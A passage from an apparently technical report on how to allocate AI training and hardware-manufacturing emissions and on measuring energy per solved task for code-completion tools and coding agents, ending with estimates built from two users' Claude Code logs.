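In month 6, the provider could report either 5 grams or 0.5 grams for the same tokens. Dividing by tokens served to date requires no forecast, but every new figure makes the earlier ones obsolete. If customers recorded the current figure every six months and never revised their earlier records, they would have counted about 21,700 tonnes by month 18, more than twice what training emitted.

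Dividing training's impact by expected lifetime tokens gives a stable figure, but it depends on the provider's own forecast. A provider that doubles its forecast halves its reported training share without changing anything else. The monthly charge requires only a forecast of service life, but it makes identical answers look worse in months with less use, because the charge is spread over fewer tokens.

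If a better model appears and the provider retires this one after 18 months, the lifetime forecast leaves 4,000 of the 10,000 tonnes unassigned, and the monthly charge leaves 2,500. Bashir and colleagues propose starting with a cautious forecast, revising it every quarter or year, and applying each new rate to later requests. When the provider retires the model, it spreads any remainder over all the requests the model served. In the example, the final figure is 0.83 grams per 1,000 tokens, so a customer who recorded 0.50 has to add 0.33. This satisfies the ISO rule that shares must add up to the total, but it means reopening accounts that customers may have closed a year earlier.

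Training's share of the emissions per request falls as a model is used more. For a model that took about 45,000 megawatt-hours to train, Bashir and colleagues calculate that training makes up 94% of the emissions per request at 10 million requests a day, even with a narrow boundary. At 2.5 billion requests a day, it makes up 6% with the narrow boundary and 25% with a wide one. Hugging Face cites an estimate of 4.2 million active users for Le Chat, so a training share of 95% for Large 2 is plausible.

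When a programmer decides whether to send one more call, the training emissions have already occurred, so none of them should be assigned to that call. Mistral AI calls its per-answer results "marginal" and so leaves out training, but it includes server manufacturing, which one more answer doesn't cause either. Over a longer period, steady demand for a model gives its developer a reason to train the next one. A consequential assessment would have to estimate that effect rather than divide the last training run's emissions among calls.

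### Failed runs and reused base models

The final training run is often less than half of the work. It accounted for 50% of the project total for the language model OLMo, 37% for BLOOM and 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. If the 10,000 tonnes in the example covered only the final run, the whole project would have emitted 27,000 tonnes at BLOOM's ratio and 250,000 at Moshi's.

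Few developers publish enough data to calculate this ratio. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, put the training of a small French model at 21.1 tonnes of CO2e. They acknowledge that this figure is probably too low by an unknown factor because it covers the documented run but leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, cites estimates that research and development computing accounts for 40% to 52% of total operating expenses at three AI companies. Spending is only a rough guide to emissions, but it suggests that published training runs are a small part of the total.

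Failed runs arguably belong in the final model's footprint, because the developer needed those experiments to produce it. A factory likewise assigns the footprint of its scrap to the parts it sells. Work that uses half or more of the energy is also too large to omit under ISO 14044. The arguments against counting failed runs are that the GHG Protocol's exemption for research and development could cover them, and that an experiment may inform several later models as well as the next release. Bashir and colleagues propose that developers publish the ratio of all computing time to final-run time, so that readers can include or exclude the failed runs.

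Training emissions also have to be divided when one model is built from another. Suppose a developer emits 10,000 tonnes training a base model, sells access to it, and later emits another 500 tonnes turning it into a coding model. If the coding model is assigned only the extra 500 tonnes, its reported training emissions are a twentieth of the base model's. If it is assigned the full 10,500 and the base model is still assigned 10,000, the two reports add up to almost twice the real emissions. The Shapley value would split the shared 10,000 tonnes equally, giving 5,000 to the base model and 5,500 to the coding model. A third model built on the same base would lower both shares, so the developer would have to revise the earlier figures again.

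With open models, the later developers are often different organisations from the original trainer. Bashir and colleagues describe three possible rules for reporting training emissions: only the original trainer reports them, the trainer publishes an amount for each download or call, or each later user declares a share and explains how it chose that share. They favour none of the three, and no industry has adopted one. A single model's training may also have no clear end if the developer keeps updating it. The developer can treat each update as a new model or add its emissions to those of the original.

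In *Estimating the Environmental Impact of Generative-AI Services Using an LCA-Based Methodology*, an early assessment of Stable Diffusion, Berthelot, Jay and colleagues divided the training of each version by the visits they expected while it was online. Version 1.4 took 12,800 kWh to train and lasted two months, or 6,400 kWh per month. Its successor took 33,900 kWh but lasted ten months, or about 3,400 kWh per month. With equal monthly traffic, version 1.4 would have had nearly twice the training share per picture, only because its owner replaced it sooner. Including earlier versions that the service had never offered on a large scale substantially raised the climate result, even for a full year of use.

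### Where training differs from factory tooling

Manufacturers have long divided one-off costs among an uncertain number of products. A company that pays €100,000 for a mould and expects to make a million bottle caps with it adds 10 cents to each cap's cost. If it sells only half a million, it should have added 20 cents. A company pays for a training run, like a mould, before the first sale.

But a mould's maker can say roughly how many parts it will produce before it wears out, which sets an upper limit on the forecast. A model has no such limit, because its parameters do not wear out. It can serve any number of answers until a competitor releases something better, and nobody can predict that date from the model itself. A mould's owner also knows where it is and can count the caps, whereas the developer of an open model cannot track every copy or count the answers, because anyone can copy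 the file. An old model can also be the starting point for many others, while a worn mould is of no use for making the next one.

If the bottle caps sell badly, the company can write off the rest of the mould's cost as a loss without assigning it to any cap. An attributional assessment that counts the mould can't write off emissions, so it has to assign the rest to the caps already sold.

### Manufacturing the accelerators

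The emissions from making hardware must also be divided up, but over the hardware's years or hours of service instead of over answers. Mistral AI had to approximate the manufacturing emissions of its GPUs because no reliable inventory existed. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* calls on suppliers such as Nvidia to be more transparent.

Better figures have since appeared. Nvidia commissioned an assessment of its H100 accelerator that covers everything from raw materials to final assembly, according to its *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*. The total is 1,312 kg of CO2e for a board with eight accelerators, or 164 kg each. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) estimate 225 kg from the chip's size, the amount of memory and a constant for everything else.

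The two estimates differ less in their totals than in their breakdowns. Morand and colleagues assign 176 kg to memory and 16 kg to the main chip, whereas Nvidia assigns about 68 kg and 42 kg. Morand and colleagues also put resource depletion at about 6 grams of antimony equivalent per card. Almost all of it comes from their constant for parts such as the circuit board and heat sink. They took that constant from an older card, so their model can't show whether newer boards use more scarce metal.

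Which equipment is included changes the result more than the disagreement about the card does. Lucie's developers trained it on a section of the Jean Zay supercomputer in France that has 1,456 H100s, and Léobet and colleagues report that section's manufacturing emissions. Dividing their totals by the number of accelerators gives the third and fifth rows below.

| What the figure covers | kg CO2e per accelerator |
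|---|---|
| H100, NVIDIA | 164 |
| H100, Morand and colleagues | 225 |
| H100 and its share of the server, Léobet and colleagues | 514 |
| Accelerator and its share of the server, Berget AI | 1,000 |
| H100, server, storage, power supply and cooling, Léobet and colleagues | 1,490 |

Léobet and colleagues spread the servers' emissions over ten years (six of heavy use and four of lighter use) and the cooling system's over 20. They then divided each year's share by the hours the accelerators were in use (about 88% of the time), so that the hours in use also account for the idle hours' share. This gives 17 grams of manufacturing and related emissions per accelerator-hour, plus 20 grams from electricity.

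Spreading the servers' emissions over five years instead, as Berget AI does, would raise the total from 37 to 43 grams. If the accelerators were in use only half the time, the manufacturing share would rise to 30 grams. Such low use is realistic for a service that answers users, because demand varies through the day. Berthelot and colleagues assumed that accelerators were busy 80% of the time in training but 40% when generating pictures.

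As with Berget AI's Swedish calls, manufacturing is a large part of Lucie's footprint (almost half) because the grid is clean. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, manufacturing would be less than 5%. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, adds about 16% to electricity emissions to account for GPU manufacturing. Such a percentage holds only for a particular grid, service life and rate of use, so an analyst can't safely apply it to another data centre.

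Second-hand hardware raises the problem of reuse again. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) examines older Nvidia accelerators that served three years in a data centre and could run language models for another five. It calculates their footprint in two ways, assigning the second owner either all the manufacturing emissions or none. Sharing those emissions in proportion to years of service would assign three-eighths to the first owner and five-eighths to the second, but the first owner would need to know about the later use when it reports its emissions.

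Making newer accelerators produces more emissions, but they also do more work. A breakdown by NVIDIA implies about 2,300 kg, half of it from memory, for a board with eight B200 chips. That is 75% more than for the H100 board. Emissions also depend on how manufacturers assemble the chips. Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, modelled the effect of doubling a GPU's computing units and memory. Its manufacturing emissions rose by 89% with the parts stacked on top of each other and by 141% with the less compact 2.5D design.

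NVIDIA reports that manufacturing emissions per exaflop, or billion billion operations, fell from 0.66 grams with the H100 to 0.50 with the B200. The rate is the board's manufacturing emissions divided by all the operations it is expected to perform in its life. If a data centre replaces a B200 after half those operations, its rate doubles to 1 gram, which is higher than the rate for an H100 used for its full life.

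## Code completion and coding agents measured on known hardware

No large provider has published energy measurements for coding work, but researchers can download an open coding model and run it on a machine with power sensors. They then know which chip ran the model, how many users shared it and whether the code was correct. However, these models are mostly smaller than the commercial ones, and the machines often serve only a few users.

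### Completion on a single accelerator

A completion tool suggests the next lines while a programmer types. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, measured 25 open models of about 1 to 20 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100 accelerator. In the first test, the models filled gaps in short programs (340 in Python, 355 in Java and 343 in Rust), and the researchers checked the results with test cases. In the second, the models predicted the next line of a Python or Java file when given 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of code, and the researchers scored how closely each prediction matched the real line.

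The figures cover only the accelerator and exclude the 47 watts it draws when idle. Including idle power would raise the energy by about 20% for most of the models. One model with 7 billion parameters generated only about 73 tokens a second, so the accelerator was probably handling one request at a time. A busy commercial service would use much less energy per token.

In the next-line test, Alizadeh and colleagues estimated that writing one token took as much energy as reading about 121. The estimate comes from a regression with a wide margin of error, and ratios from about 30 to more than 200 would fit the data. At 121 to 1, reading 32,000 tokens of context takes as much energy as writing 264, about twice the longest answer the test allowed. Long contexts also increased the energy needed to write each token. For the smallest Qwen model working in Python, it rose from 1.11 joules with 2,000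 tokens of context to 2.00 with 32,000, and the predictions didn't get better.

Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, saved energy mainly when the models generated many tokens. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy by roughly a third in the gap-filling test but only about 6% in the next-line test. Quantization helps most in decode, when the chip fetches the parameters again for every token.

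### Energy per solved task

Energy per solved task assigns the energy of failed attempts to the successes:

energy per solved task = energy of all attempts, including failures ÷ number of tasks solved

In this example with invented numbers, two models each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per attempt | 2 Wh | 5 Wh |
| Energy for 100 attempts | 200 Wh | 500 Wh |
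| Tasks solved | 20 | 80 |
| Energy per solved task | 10 Wh | 6.25 Wh |

Model A uses 60% less energy per attempt but 60% more per solved task. It would have to solve at least 32 of the 100 tasks to match model B's energy per solved task. Trying model A first doesn't save energy either. If the team gives all 100 tasks to model A and passes the 80 failures to model B, which solves 60 of them, the total is 600 Wh for 80 solved tasks, or 7.5 Wh each.

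The Python results from Alizadeh and colleagues include a case of this reversal. The table covers the 16-bit versions of five models. The last column shows each model's total energy divided by its success rate, relative to the lowest such value in the study.

| Model | Joules per output token | Wh for all Python tasks | Solved | Energy per solved task, lowest = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.04 | 16.6 | 57% | 1.0 |
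| Gemma 2B | 1.25 | 24.5 | 25% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.10 | 31.2 | 88% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.74 | 48.5 | 6% | 29 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 6.02 | 103.4 | 76% | 4.6 |

Gemma 2B used less energy per attempt than the larger Qwen model but 2.8 times as much per solved task, about 0.3 watt-hours compared with 0.1. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B used the least energy per token of all the models but the most per solved task, because it wrote about four times as many tokens as the small Qwen model and nearly all its programs failed.

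These rankings change from one language to another. In Java, the larger Qwen model solved only 30% of the tasks, and its energy per solved task was about the same as Gemma's. In Rust, its energy per solved task was again lower than Gemma's, by about a third.

The measure also ignores task difficulty. Model A's 20 solved tasks in the example are probably the easiest ones, so its 10 Wh achieves less than the same 10 Wh spent on a hard task. The best comparison of two models uses tasks that both can solve, or reports the unsolved tasks alongside the result. Benchmarks include tests that determine whether a task is solved, but in everyday work a team has to use a looser criterion, such as a merged change.

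### Suggestions that nobody uses

A completion tool sends most of its requests on its own, after a short pause in the programmer's typing. Many of the answers never appear on screen, because the programmer has already typed something else. Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy (2024), in *Green My LLM*, recorded what became of them. They asked 20 volunteers, 13 students and 7 professionals, to program the game Connect Four in Java in about an hour with GitHub Copilot, then the most widely used assistant. Copilot sent 9,634 requests. A poster by Coignion and colleagues breaks them down:

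| Outcome | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Cancelled before completion | 55.4% |
| Empty result | 13.8% |
| Shown but not accepted | 19.5% |
| Accepted but later removed | 2.6% |
| Accepted and still in the code at the end | 8.5% |

If the functional unit is an accepted suggestion, its energy should include that of all the other requests. It isn't possible to know in advance which suggestion the programmer will accept, so the tool has to generate the unwanted ones too. There is also no other product to which their energy could be allocated, and ISO 14044 requires the allocated shares to add up to the total. A programmer sometimes learns something from a rejected suggestion and then writes the code differently. This is a reason to use a broader unit, such as a finished program, but the energy of the rejected suggestion would still count towards it.

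Copilot sent nine requests for each suggestion accepted, but most of those requests used little energy. The researchers could not meter Copilot's servers, so they replayed the recorded requests on their own machine, which had four A100 accelerators and ran StarCoder models of 7 to 15.5 billion parameters. Over 829 simulations, they varied the model, the settings and the number of programmers, and measured the energy used by the processor and accelerators. Almost 70% of the requests were cancelled or empty, but dropping them saved only 15% of the energy on average, because the server stops early on such requests. The other 85% went to the 2,944 suggestions shown to the volunteers, who accepted 1,066. If the suggestions shown all took about the same energy, the total energy per accepted suggestion was more than three times the energy needed to generate one, and the total per suggestion that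 stayed in the code was more than four times that amount.

Those multiples depend on who is programming. The students accepted 1.26 suggestions for each one they rejected and the professionals accepted 0.67, so more energy is wasted on rejected suggestions for each one a professional accepts. GitHub could calculate the multiple for its own users because Copilot's telemetry records whether an accepted suggestion is still unchanged at intervals from 30 seconds to ten minutes later, according to *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022).

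Sharing the server affected energy use more than cancelling requests did. Coignion and colleagues measured 127 watt-hours per programmer per hour when five programmers used a dedicated server set up for fast answers. With 50 programmers on the same server, the figure fell to 21, about what the volunteers' laptop used. At the average of nine requests a minute, that comes to about 2.1 watt-hours per accepted suggestion for the small team and 0.35 for the large one. Both figures assume that everybody works at once and that someone switches the server off afterwards. The server drew about 270 watts when idle, so leaving it on overnight would add a lot to the small team's figure.

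The models in the replay are old, and current assistants do far more than complete lines. The results are still useful for estimating the ratio of wanted to unwanted work, which depends more on how the tool triggers requests than on the model.

### Single agents and teams of agents

An agent makes many model calls for one task, which is worthwhile only if the extra calls produce enough additional correct work. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) compared four set-ups: a single query with no agent, one agent, two agents, and a larger team of agents with different roles. They used six open models and two prompt styles on three hardware platforms (a developer's workstation and two servers). The five tasks were generating code, spotting technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain), detecting security vulnerabilities, parsing log files, and analysing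 log files.

Teams of agents used 6.36 times as much energy as a single query on average and took 6.07 times as long. They had the highest average accuracy only in vulnerability detection, while the single query was the most accurate in the other four tasks.

Astekin and colleagues then found 66 Pareto-optimal set-ups, meaning that no alternative did better on accuracy, energy or time without doing worse on another of the three. Of these, 36 used a single query, 23 used a single agent, six used two agents and one used a larger team of agents. The choice of prompt could matter more than the number of agents. In log parsing, changing the prompt alone moved accuracy from 3.4% to 54.3%.

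If a single query is right more than 16% of the time, a team that uses 6.36 times the energy will use more energy per correct answer, even if it is always right. Its higher quality may still justify using it where a missed vulnerability would be expensive, despite the lower energy efficiency.

All five tasks fit into one query, in which the model receives the code or the log and returns an answer. Fixing a bug in a large project requires finding the relevant files, running the tests and trying again, so these results don't show that a single query could replace a coding agent in ordinary use.

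### Failed runs on a laptop

*AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured agents on that kind of task using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that users of open-source software reported and that people have checked are solvable. For each problem, the agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The researchers ran Qwen3-Coder, a model with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active at a time, on an Apple M1 Max laptop and logged the laptop's power ten times a second. The measured energy includes the model's computation and the commands the agent ran, but not the processor's baseline power.

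| | Runs | Average time | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 94 | 275 seconds | 1.47 Wh |
| Failed | 406 | 544 seconds | 3.00 Wh |
| All | 500 | 494 seconds | 2.72 Wh |

A failed run used twice as much energy as a successful one, because the agent keeps trying when it hasn't solved the task. All 500 runs together used about 1,358 watt-hours, or 14.4 watt-hours for each of the 94 solved tasks. That is almost ten times the 1.47 watt-hours found by averaging only the successful runs, because failed runs used about 90% of the energy.

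The tenfold gap comes mostly from the low success rate of 19%. The best commercial model in the next study solved 81% of the tasks on a related benchmark. At that rate, if failures still took twice as much energy as successes, each solved task would take only about 1.5 times the energy of a successful run. The 14.4 watt-hours therefore apply to a small model on a laptop with one user, and can't be used as an estimate for a commercial agent.

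Pham and colleagues also tested AgentStop, a program that reduces waste by ending runs that look likely to fail. It uses signals the model already produces: how improbable its least likely words were at each step, how much it wrote, and how much it repeated its previous step. Stopping runs after the fifth step reduced wasted energy by 18% to 19% while losing fewer than 5% of the successes. On this benchmark, that would lower the energy per solved task by about an eighth. Lowering the agent's limit from 100 steps to 60 would also help, since no run that went past 60 steps solved its task.

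### Carbon per solved task for three commercial models

Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026), in *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*, compared commercial coding agents by estimating their energy use, without metering it. They multiplied the number of tokens each model wrote by a per-token energy factor derived from assumptions about the model's architecture and the servers that run it. They then applied Sweden's average grid carbon intensity of 25.6 grams per kWh and added a per-token amount for manufacturing the hardware.

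Each model attempted the first 50 problems of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set from the same family. The results cover 48 problems for two of the models and 45 for Claude Opus 4.6. All of these problems come from two Python projects. The token counts in the table were calculated from the energy and the factors.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.3-codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 25.0% | 81.2% | 68.9% |
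| Assumed mWh per output token | 0.48 | 2.43 | 6.68 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 4,800 | 12,000 | 6,200 |
| Estimated Wh per attempt | 2.3 | 29.2 | 41.7 |
| Milligrams CO2e per attempt | 128 | 1,363 | 1,936 |
| Milligrams CO2e per solved task | 511 | 1,677 | 2,811 |

Measuring energy per solved task narrows the gap between the smallest and largest estimates from a factor of 15 to a factor of 5.5, but GPT-4.1-mini still has the lowest estimate. That ranking depends heavily on the energy assumed per token. Opus wrote only 30% more tokens per attempt than GPT-4.1-mini, so almost all of the 18-fold difference in energy comes from the assumption that Opus uses 14 times as much energy per token. An error in the assumed size of either model would therefore change the comparison.

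The estimates also leave out the energy used to process input, although input made up more than 99% of all tokens, or at least 99 input tokens for every output token. If an output token takes 121 times as much energy as an input token, as in the completion study, processing all the input without caching would add at least 80% to the energy. If it takes 30 times as much, the total would more than quadruple. Caching reduces these additions by an unknown amount. Ruf and colleagues point out that the omission favours weak models, which make more calls and build up more context. GPT-4.1-mini needed 54 rounds per task, compared with 24 for Opus. It is unknown whether counting input would reverse the ranking.

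The three extra problems are missing for Opus because its runs on them timed out. By definition, energy per solved task should include the energy those runs used, even though they produced nothing. Counting them as failures lowers Opus's success rate to 64.6%.

The milligram figures are small mainly because Sweden's grid emits little carbon per kWh. At the European average of 248 grams per kWh, which Ruf and colleagues use elsewhere, an Opus attempt would emit about 11 grams instead of 1.9.

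### Carrying measurements over to closed models

CLEER, the method behind the Sustainable AI Group's dashboard, tries to replace assumed energy factors with measurements. The name stands for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range. The method has three main steps:

1. Benchmark. The group ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware. It varied the chips, the batch size and the way it split a model across chips, and recorded how speed and power changed.
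2. Match. For each closed model, it looks for the open models whose observed performance is closest.
3. Project. It places the closed model on the power curves measured for those open models and reads off an energy per token, with a range.

For the same task, the resulting energy factors vary more than 30-fold between models. Larger models such as Opus used nearly four times as much energy on average as light ones such as Haiku. For the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat, and a heavy session used over 100 times as much. Price was an unreliable guide to energy use, because the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about one in five comparisons.

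Matching is the weakest step because performance that outsiders can observe, such as speed, doesn't determine energy. Time and energy rose together almost perfectly in the study by Astekin and colleagues, but the researchers knew the hardware. Suppose a closed model writes 50 tokens a second for each user on a server that draws 6 kilowatts. If better software lets the server handle 120 users instead of 20, the energy per thousand tokens falls from 1.7 watt-hours to 0.28, but each customer still sees 50 tokens a second. The speed-based estimates by Jegham and colleagues, which assumed a single batch size, had the same problem. CLEER can give a range because it tests many configurations, but the range is only right if it covers the provider's actual setup.

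Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs, and outsiders have no tool to measure their power use, so the group estimates Gemini separately. It starts from Google's published figure for accelerator energy and adjusts it using Gemini's observed performance, the chips' published power and assumptions about how Google deploys them. The group also calibrates its GPU-based estimates against the few figures that providers have disclosed, so agreement with those figures is not an independent check on the method.

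The group also reports no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, and concludes that frontier models aren't necessarily becoming more efficient. CLEER is poorly suited to testing this, because its matching can miss the energy saved when a provider fits more users onto each server without changing the speed they see. Google's measurements showed a 33-fold fall in the energy used by its median prompt in one year, though part of that may come from sending prompts to smaller models.

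The group's comparisons between models are more reliable than its absolute numbers when an error, such as assuming too small a batch size, affects all the models alike. They are less reliable across providers, which may differ in ways the group can't see. According to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive, told Heatmap he hoped that providers who thought the estimates were wrong would prove it with data. The group says it can replace its estimates with such data as soon as they are available.

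For coding, the more immediate limit is that the Sustainable AI Group's dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens per session, so differences between models reflect energy per token, not how much each model tends to write. In the SWE-bench Lite runs, GPT-5.3-codex wrote almost twice as many tokens per attempt as Opus and solved more of the problems. A team choosing between two agents would have to combine CLEER's factors with its own token counts and success rates to get the energy per solved task.

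## Two users' estimates from their Claude Code logs

A team needs its own token counts to apply per-token energy factors to its work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records the fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output of every model call in a log on the user's computer. Anthropic doesn't publish how much energy those tokens use, so users have to find the factors elsewhere.

Simon Couch estimated in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that his median session used 41 watt-hours. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated that his own median session used about 600 watt-hours, in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), an article re-posted by Skeptical Science.

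### Epoch AI's model of a ChatGPT query

Couch started from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), which estimates the energy of a query to GPT-4o from the arithmetic the model has to do:

1. GPT-4o uses about 100 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter. An answer of 500 tokens takes 100 trillion operations.
2. An Nvidia H100 accelerator can perform 989 trillion operations a second, but inference achieves only about 10% of that. The answer therefore takes about one second of accelerator time.
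3. Including its share of the server and the building, an H100 draws up to 1,500 watts, and on average about 70% of that. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 watt-hours.

OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters or how busy its chips are, so the first two steps rely on informed guesses. Epoch AI tried to err on the high side, and found that other assumptions could give results from about 0.1 to 4 watt-hours. Its estimate is a tenth of de Vries's older estimate of 3 watt-hours, mainly because he assumed 2,000 output tokens per query.

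Long inputs take much more energy than short ones. The model relates every input token to the others, so part of the work grows with the square of the input's length. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 watt-hours for a query with 10,000 input tokens and 40 watt-hours for one with 100,000. With caching, a chat that begins with a long document uses this energy only once. Developers have probably found more efficient ways to handle very long inputs, since Google offers models that accept a million tokens or more, but Epoch AI did not know whether OpenAI used such methods.

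### From one query to four factors

Epoch AI's figures cover whole queries, whereas Claude Code's logs separate four kinds of token. Anthropic charged five times as much for an output token as for an input token, so Couch assumed that an output token also used five times as much energy. For the query with 10,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens, the calculation is:

input rate = 2.5 Wh ÷ (0.01 + 5 × 0.00053) million tokens = 2.5 ÷ 0.01265 ≈ 198 Wh per million tokens

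The output rate is five times that, or about 990 watt-hours per million tokens. The same calculation for the query with 100,000 input tokens gives 390 for input and 1,950 for output. Couch used these higher rates because his sessions regularly reached Claude's limit of 200,000 tokens and he wanted a pessimistic estimate. Anthropic charged 10% of the input price for cache reads and 125% for cache writes, so he scaled their energy in the same way.

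| | Price for Claude Opus 4.5, $ per million tokens | Couch's factor, Wh per million tokens | Wh per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 5.00 | 390 | 78 |
| Cache writes | 6.25 | 490 | 78 |
| Cache reads | 0.50 | 39 | 78 |
| Output | 25.00 | 1,950 | 78 |

The last column is constant because Couch derived every factor from the price list. For Opus 4.5, the model he mostly used, his method amounts to multiplying the list price of a session by 78 watt-hours per dollar.

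His median session had 24 model calls, five for messages he typed and 19 for the results of commands the agent ran. The calls processed 592,439 tokens and used 41 watt-hours by his factors, 138 times Epoch AI's figure for a typical query. His median day came to 1,300 watt-hours, which he compares to running the dishwasher one more time. That equals 32 median sessions, although he usually programs for only a few hours a day with two or three sessions open at once. A few long sessions probably used most of the energy, so the median session is probably a poor guide to the total, as with Google's median prompt.

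The 41 watt-hours may be too high. The session's calls processed an average of about 25,000 tokens, while the energy factors came from a 100,000-token query. The rates from the 10,000-token query would give about 21 watt-hours. Couch also had to assume that Opus 4.5 used about as much energy per token as GPT-4o. He thought Opus was probably larger but that Anthropic served it more efficiently.

### Eight weeks of Hausfather's use

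From 31 May to 25 July 2026, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, mostly for programming and data analysis. They triggered more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that these calls used about 170 kWh of data-centre electricity (range 70 to 330). The same number of chat prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh at the 0.24 watt-hours that Google reported for a median prompt.

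Dividing 170 kWh by the number of prompts gives a mean of about 150 watt-hours per prompt. Fast Company Middle East mistakenly called this figure a median and reported it as 150 kilowatt-hours, which is a thousand times too high.

Hausfather applied three sets of factors to his token counts:

- Factors from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, published in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*: 320 watt-hours per million input tokens and 960 per million output tokens, multiplied by a PUE of 1.10.
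- Couch's four factors.
- Coefficients from a tool called claude-carbon, which infers each model's energy from its price. They run from about 0.3 joules per token for a small Claude model to 2 for a large one.

Cache reads matter most to the estimate. They made up about 96% of Hausfather's tokens, while the text the model wrote made up 0.4%. He assumed that a cache read used 10% of the energy of fresh input, the same ratio as Anthropic's prices, and tested 1% and 25% as limits. Applying Watershed's factors to his published token shares nearly reproduces his whole range. The table treats cache writes as fresh input.

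| | Tokens, millions | Cache reads at 1%, kWh | Cache reads at 10%, kWh | Cache reads at 25%, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3,072 | 10 | 98 | 246 |
| Fresh input and cache writes | 115 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Output | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total with PUE of 1.10 | 3,200 | 65 | 162 | 325 |

Couch's factors give about 200 kWh for the same tokens, roughly a quarter more than the middle column. The choice between these two sets of factors affects the total much less than the assumption about cache reads, which changes it fivefold.

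Hausfather calls the three methods independent, but they share an important input. Couch's factors and the claude-carbon coefficients both come from prices, and so does the 10% that Hausfather added to Watershed's factors. If Anthropic's cache discount differs greatly from the energy it saves, all three central estimates could be wrong in the same direction. (Measurements of how the model uses its stored context can narrow the range.)

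Over a full year, Hausfather's use would come to about 1,100 kWh. At the location-based US grid average of 341 grams per kWh, that is roughly 370 kg of CO2e, slightly more than he calculates for running an electric clothes dryer. He excluded his laptop because its 50 watts were negligible compared with the data centre's consumption.

### Why the median sessions differ

Both men's sessions used similar amounts of energy per token:

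| Median session | Couch | Hausfather |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 24 | More than 100 |
| Tokens | 592,439 | About 10 million |
| Energy | 41 Wh | About 600 Wh |
| Energy per million tokens | 69 Wh | About 60 Wh |

Hausfather's session processed about 17 times as many tokens as Couch's and used about 15 times as much energy. If it had 100 calls, each would have handled about 100,000 tokens, compared with 25,000 in Couch's session. Roughly four times as many calls, each with four times as much context, would account for nearly all the difference. Hausfather often had the agent start subagents to work on parts of large data-analysis projects.

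But the amount of work doesn't explain every difference between estimates. Hausfather compares his session with a calculator by the writer Andy Masley, which gives about 459 watt-hours for a Claude Opus session of 100,000 tokens. That is 4,590 watt-hours per million tokens, more than 70 times Hausfather's rate. Either the calculator assumes much more energy per token, or its 100,000 tokens don't include the repeated reading of context that makes up most of the tokens in a log.

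Both men are heavy users, so their logs aren't representative of programmers in general. Couch describes himself as probably an "extreme power user", and Hausfather thinks people like him are far out in the tail of the distribution. "Work" here means tokens processed. Neither man counted the tasks the agent finished, so their figures can't show whether Hausfather got 15 times as much done in a session, or how much energy either of them used per solved task.

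### Counting the same tokens twice, or too few

The token counts are the most reliable part of both estimates, but they are easy to add up wrongly. Claude Code divides each answer into blocks, such as a passage of text or a command, and writes a separate log line for each block. Every line repeats the token counts for the entire call. Hausfather found that adding up all the lines would have overstated his token count by a factor of about 2.2, so he counted each message ID once. Couch did the same with request IDs. Anthropic also tells developers to count each message ID once in its guide to tracking costs.

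Hausfather then found a second kind of duplication. His log files were stored in two places, and Claude, which he had asked to do the analysis, counted both copies. He noticed only because the total looked too high.

Removing duplicates can instead make the count too low. Lines that Claude Code writes early in an answer may contain only a partial count of the output tokens. In *Output tokens undercounted due to first-write-wins dedup of streaming chunks*, a programmer called vibe2viable describes a call whose first line shows 9 output tokens and whose last shows 159. The popular token-counting tool ccusage kept only the first line of each call, so for one day it counted about 300,000 output tokens instead of 870,000.

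Couch's script also kept the first line for each request. He checked his token counts by calculating a month's cost, $480.64, which was within a dollar of ccusage's figure. But the two figures would also agree if both counted partial outputs. Couch probably did count partial outputs, because none of the 11 sample calls he prints has more than 90 output tokens. Hausfather's calls average about 900, so he probably had the final counts.

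*Claude Code's JSONL Logs Undercount Tokens by 100x* reports larger gaps in preliminary results from one user. Its author compared deduplicated logs with the totals in Claude Code's status bar over two days. On the busier day, the status bar showed 174 times as much fresh input and 17 times as much output as the logs, while the two sources' counts of cache reads and cache writes differed by less than a fifth. Couch's factors give 6.0 kWh for that day from the logs and 14.9 kWh from the status bar. For the other day, they give 4.4 and 5.5 kWh. The energy estimates differ less than the input and output counts because cache reads make up most of the tokens and the logs record them fairly accurately.

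### Dividing energy by price

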